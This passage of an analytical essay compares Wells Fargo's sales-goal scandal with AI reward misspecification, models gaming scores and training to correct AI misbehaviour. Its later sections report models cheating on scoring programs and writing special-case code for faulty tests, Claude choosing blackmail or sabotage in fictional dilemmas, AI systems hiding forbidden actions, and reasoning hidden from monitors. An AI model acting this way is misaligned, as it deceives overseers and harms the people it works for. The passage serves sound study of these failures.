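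The board dismissed five senior executives for cause. When Wells Fargo (2017) announced the findings, it also took back a further $28 million from Stumpf and $47 million from Tolstedt. The directors judged themselves less harshly, saying that managers had given them inaccurate reports and that they learned only from the 2016 settlements how many people the bank had dismissed. Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, objected that the report largely ignored the board's own central role. One of the two leading firms that advise shareholders on how to vote recommended voting against six of the twelve continuing directors, and the other against all twelve. The directors had an obvious interest in blaming people below them, so their evidence about the sales goals deserves more trust than their account of who should have noticed the problem.

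Public judgements of gaming depend partly on the scheme. Bentley, Bloomfield and colleagues (2016), in *Drivers of Public Opinion on the Acceptability of Distorting Performance Measures*, ran four studies of when the public accepts gaming. People judged distorted operations, such as picking easy work, mainly by how harmful they thought the distortion was, and distorted reports mainly by whether they thought it broke a norm.

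Faults in the scheme affected these judgements in opposite ways. People who thought the accounting system was unfairly withholding an employee's bonus thought it was less of a violation for him to distort the figures. But people who thought the measure was a poor guide to performance saw distortion as more harmful, which makes sense because chasing a poor measure wastes more effort than chasing a good one. So an employee can't count on sympathy just because his employer chose a bad measure. Public opinion doesn't settle what he deserves, but if a company ignores it, staff may excuse one another's distortions.

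### Causes that multiply

In the simple model with two equally valuable tasks, gaming needs both a fault in the score and an agent who cares about the score. Let L again be the share of the technician's motivation that comes from the score, and let G be the share of task 2's value that the score leaves out. His weight on task 1 is 1, and his weight on task 2 is

1 − L × G

The agent divides his effort ideally if either G or L is 0. G is 0 if the score counts both tasks fully, and L is 0 if he cares only about what the manager wants. Because the two quantities multiply, we can't say what share of the distortion is due to the scheme and what share to the agent, just as we can't say how much of a field's area is due to its length.

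Wang and Huang ask how the two remedies interact. They claim that covering more qualities in the evaluation and strengthening the system's own commitment to the designer's aims are complements, meaning that each makes the other more valuable. Their support for this is a statement that the loss has a positive cross-derivative. In other words, a gap in the evaluation does more harm when the agent is less committed. But that makes the remedies substitutes, because filling the gap must then do less good when the agent is more committed. The two-task example shows this, with the manager's loss as a percentage of the best possible value:

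| | Score ignores task 2 (G = 1) | Score gives task 2 half its value (G = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Less committed (L = 0.5) | 5.1% | 1.0% |
| More committed (L = 0.25) | 1.0% | 0.2% |

Improving the score saves 4.1 percentage points with the less committed technician and only 0.8 with the more committed one. Half of Wang and Huang's explanation is consistent with this, since they say commitment is most valuable when the evaluation covers little.

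They state the sign of the derivative without proving it, and in their model it isn't always positive. Suppose there are ten equally valuable tasks and the score either counts a task fully or ignores it. With the technician at L = 0.5, the manager loses 3.5 per cent of the ideal value if she scores one task. She loses 5.7 per cent if she scores three, because he then neglects the other seven, and the loss falls to 1.2 per cent only when she scores nine. With the technician at L = 0.25, going from one scored task to three raises the loss from 0.5 to 1.0 per cent. Over this range the remedies are complements, but only because commitment limits the damage that a wider score does.

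Developers may still be wise to work on both remedies together, as Wang and Huang recommend. Neither remedy can be made perfect, and developers build commitment through training, so a bad evaluation can affect what the system comes to care about as well as what it neglects. The model leaves out this effect by treating L and G as independent.

It also assumes that nobody can fake the added part of the score. When too many new accounts stayed empty, Wells Fargo began to require a deposit, at one time $100, before a banker received credit for a sale. This made the measure more complete, since it now captured something about whether customers used their accounts. But the goals were as hard to meet as before, so bankers who had been opening useless accounts now had a reason to move customers' money into them, and some did so without asking.

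### How norms fill the gaps

No scheme can be perfectly complete. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare reward functions with contracts, which economists and lawyers have long regarded as incomplete. People who write contracts can't foresee everything, and trying to do so costs money. They may care about things no court could verify, and they sometimes leave gaps on purpose because they expect to know more later. Reward designers face much the same difficulties, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

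If that is right, a gap in the scheme doesn't by itself prove that the designer was careless. But we also need to explain how people manage to work under incomplete contracts. A promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't mention hurricanes or rotten peas, but both sides know roughly what would happen in either case.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase of water appears in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward doesn't take vases into account. A person whose contract pays only for carrying boxes would walk around the vase, because she knows the contract has an implied term about breaking things. If she ignored that term, she might have to pay for the vase, lose her job or damage her reputation, and she would probably feel ashamed.

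A designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but the right behaviour depends on the circumstances. If the boxes contain medical equipment that injured people urgently need, the vase doesn't matter. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore conjecture that the robot will need to be able to work out what the surrounding community would say about a case that its reward doesn't cover. They don't propose giving it a list of norms, because they think that would be as hopeless as writing a complete contract.

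Current language models have some of this ability. When METR asked OpenAI's o3 about a plan to cheat that it had already made, o3 recognised that the plan went against the user's intention. But the human box-carrier also has reasons to obey the implied term, which a model that can only state the term lacks.

METR paid its human testers more for better scores, yet it knows of only one who cheated in the way the models did. Since the scoring was much the same for both, some of the difference must come from the agents or from what they could do. METR points out that people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and that a few did so. Without these, more people might have tampered with the scoring. The comparison is therefore good evidence that an incomplete scheme doesn't force people to exploit it, but weaker evidence that people are more honest than models.

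Norms can also fill a gap badly. A new banker at Wells Fargo who wasn't sure what counted as consent would sensibly have asked his manager or watched his colleagues. In some branches, he would have learned to open the account before getting consent. The bank had a written statement of its values and trained its staff in sales ethics, but staff saw their colleagues praised for selling.

### Changing the agent

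If developers can find training that works, they have more power over an AI system's motives than an employer has over a banker's. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tested several kinds of training at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They gave Claude Sonnet 4 fictional dilemmas in which it had a strong goal and could reach it unethically, such as by sabotaging a competitor's research or blackmailing someone. It took the unethical option 22 per cent of the time.

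The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations, which reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. They then wrote new examples in which the assistant also discussed its values and its reasons for refusing, and training on these reduced the rate to about 3 per cent. The assistant behaved equally well in both sets, so most of the improvement seems to have come from the reasons. This fits the earlier experiment in which a model trained on honest programs learned to cheat because the accompanying reasoning focused on passing the tests.

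In a third set of examples, which resembled the dilemmas much less, a user faced an ethical problem and the assistant gave advice. This set worked as well as a set of temptation examples with 28 times as much text. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how it should behave), the rate was 19 per cent. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AI systems cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent.

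Training on close copies of the test was also the least trustworthy method. It lowered the rate of misbehaviour on the test but did not improve the model's results in separate audits, so it improved the developers' measure of good conduct more than the conduct itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never chose blackmail, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not. The advice examples did better in the audits, which is the best reason to think they changed something more general. But these tests concerned blackmail and sabotage, and a model that would never blackmail anyone might still write special-case code to pass a faulty test, and might not treat that as an ethical question.

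Lindsey (2026), writing at the same company seven months later, is less hopeful. *Interpretability team priorities update* says that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most obvious training didn't generalise. They found a method that worked better on older models in one family of tests, while Lindsey describes how such training turns out in general.

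More specific faults may be easier to correct. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to correct ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, all ten problems already had public tests, so the agents knew what they were trying to fix. Developers have no such tests to train against when they want a model to respect limits that nobody has thought of yet.

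Checking whether training has changed a model's motives is also getting harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a model could keep the same motive and show less of it. For this reason, METR suggests that when developers catch a model exploiting a flaw in its training, repairing the scoring program might work better than penalising the model. With a penalty, the model is also still rewarded for any cheating that the monitor misses, whereas a repair removes the reward for that exploit whether or not the model is caught.
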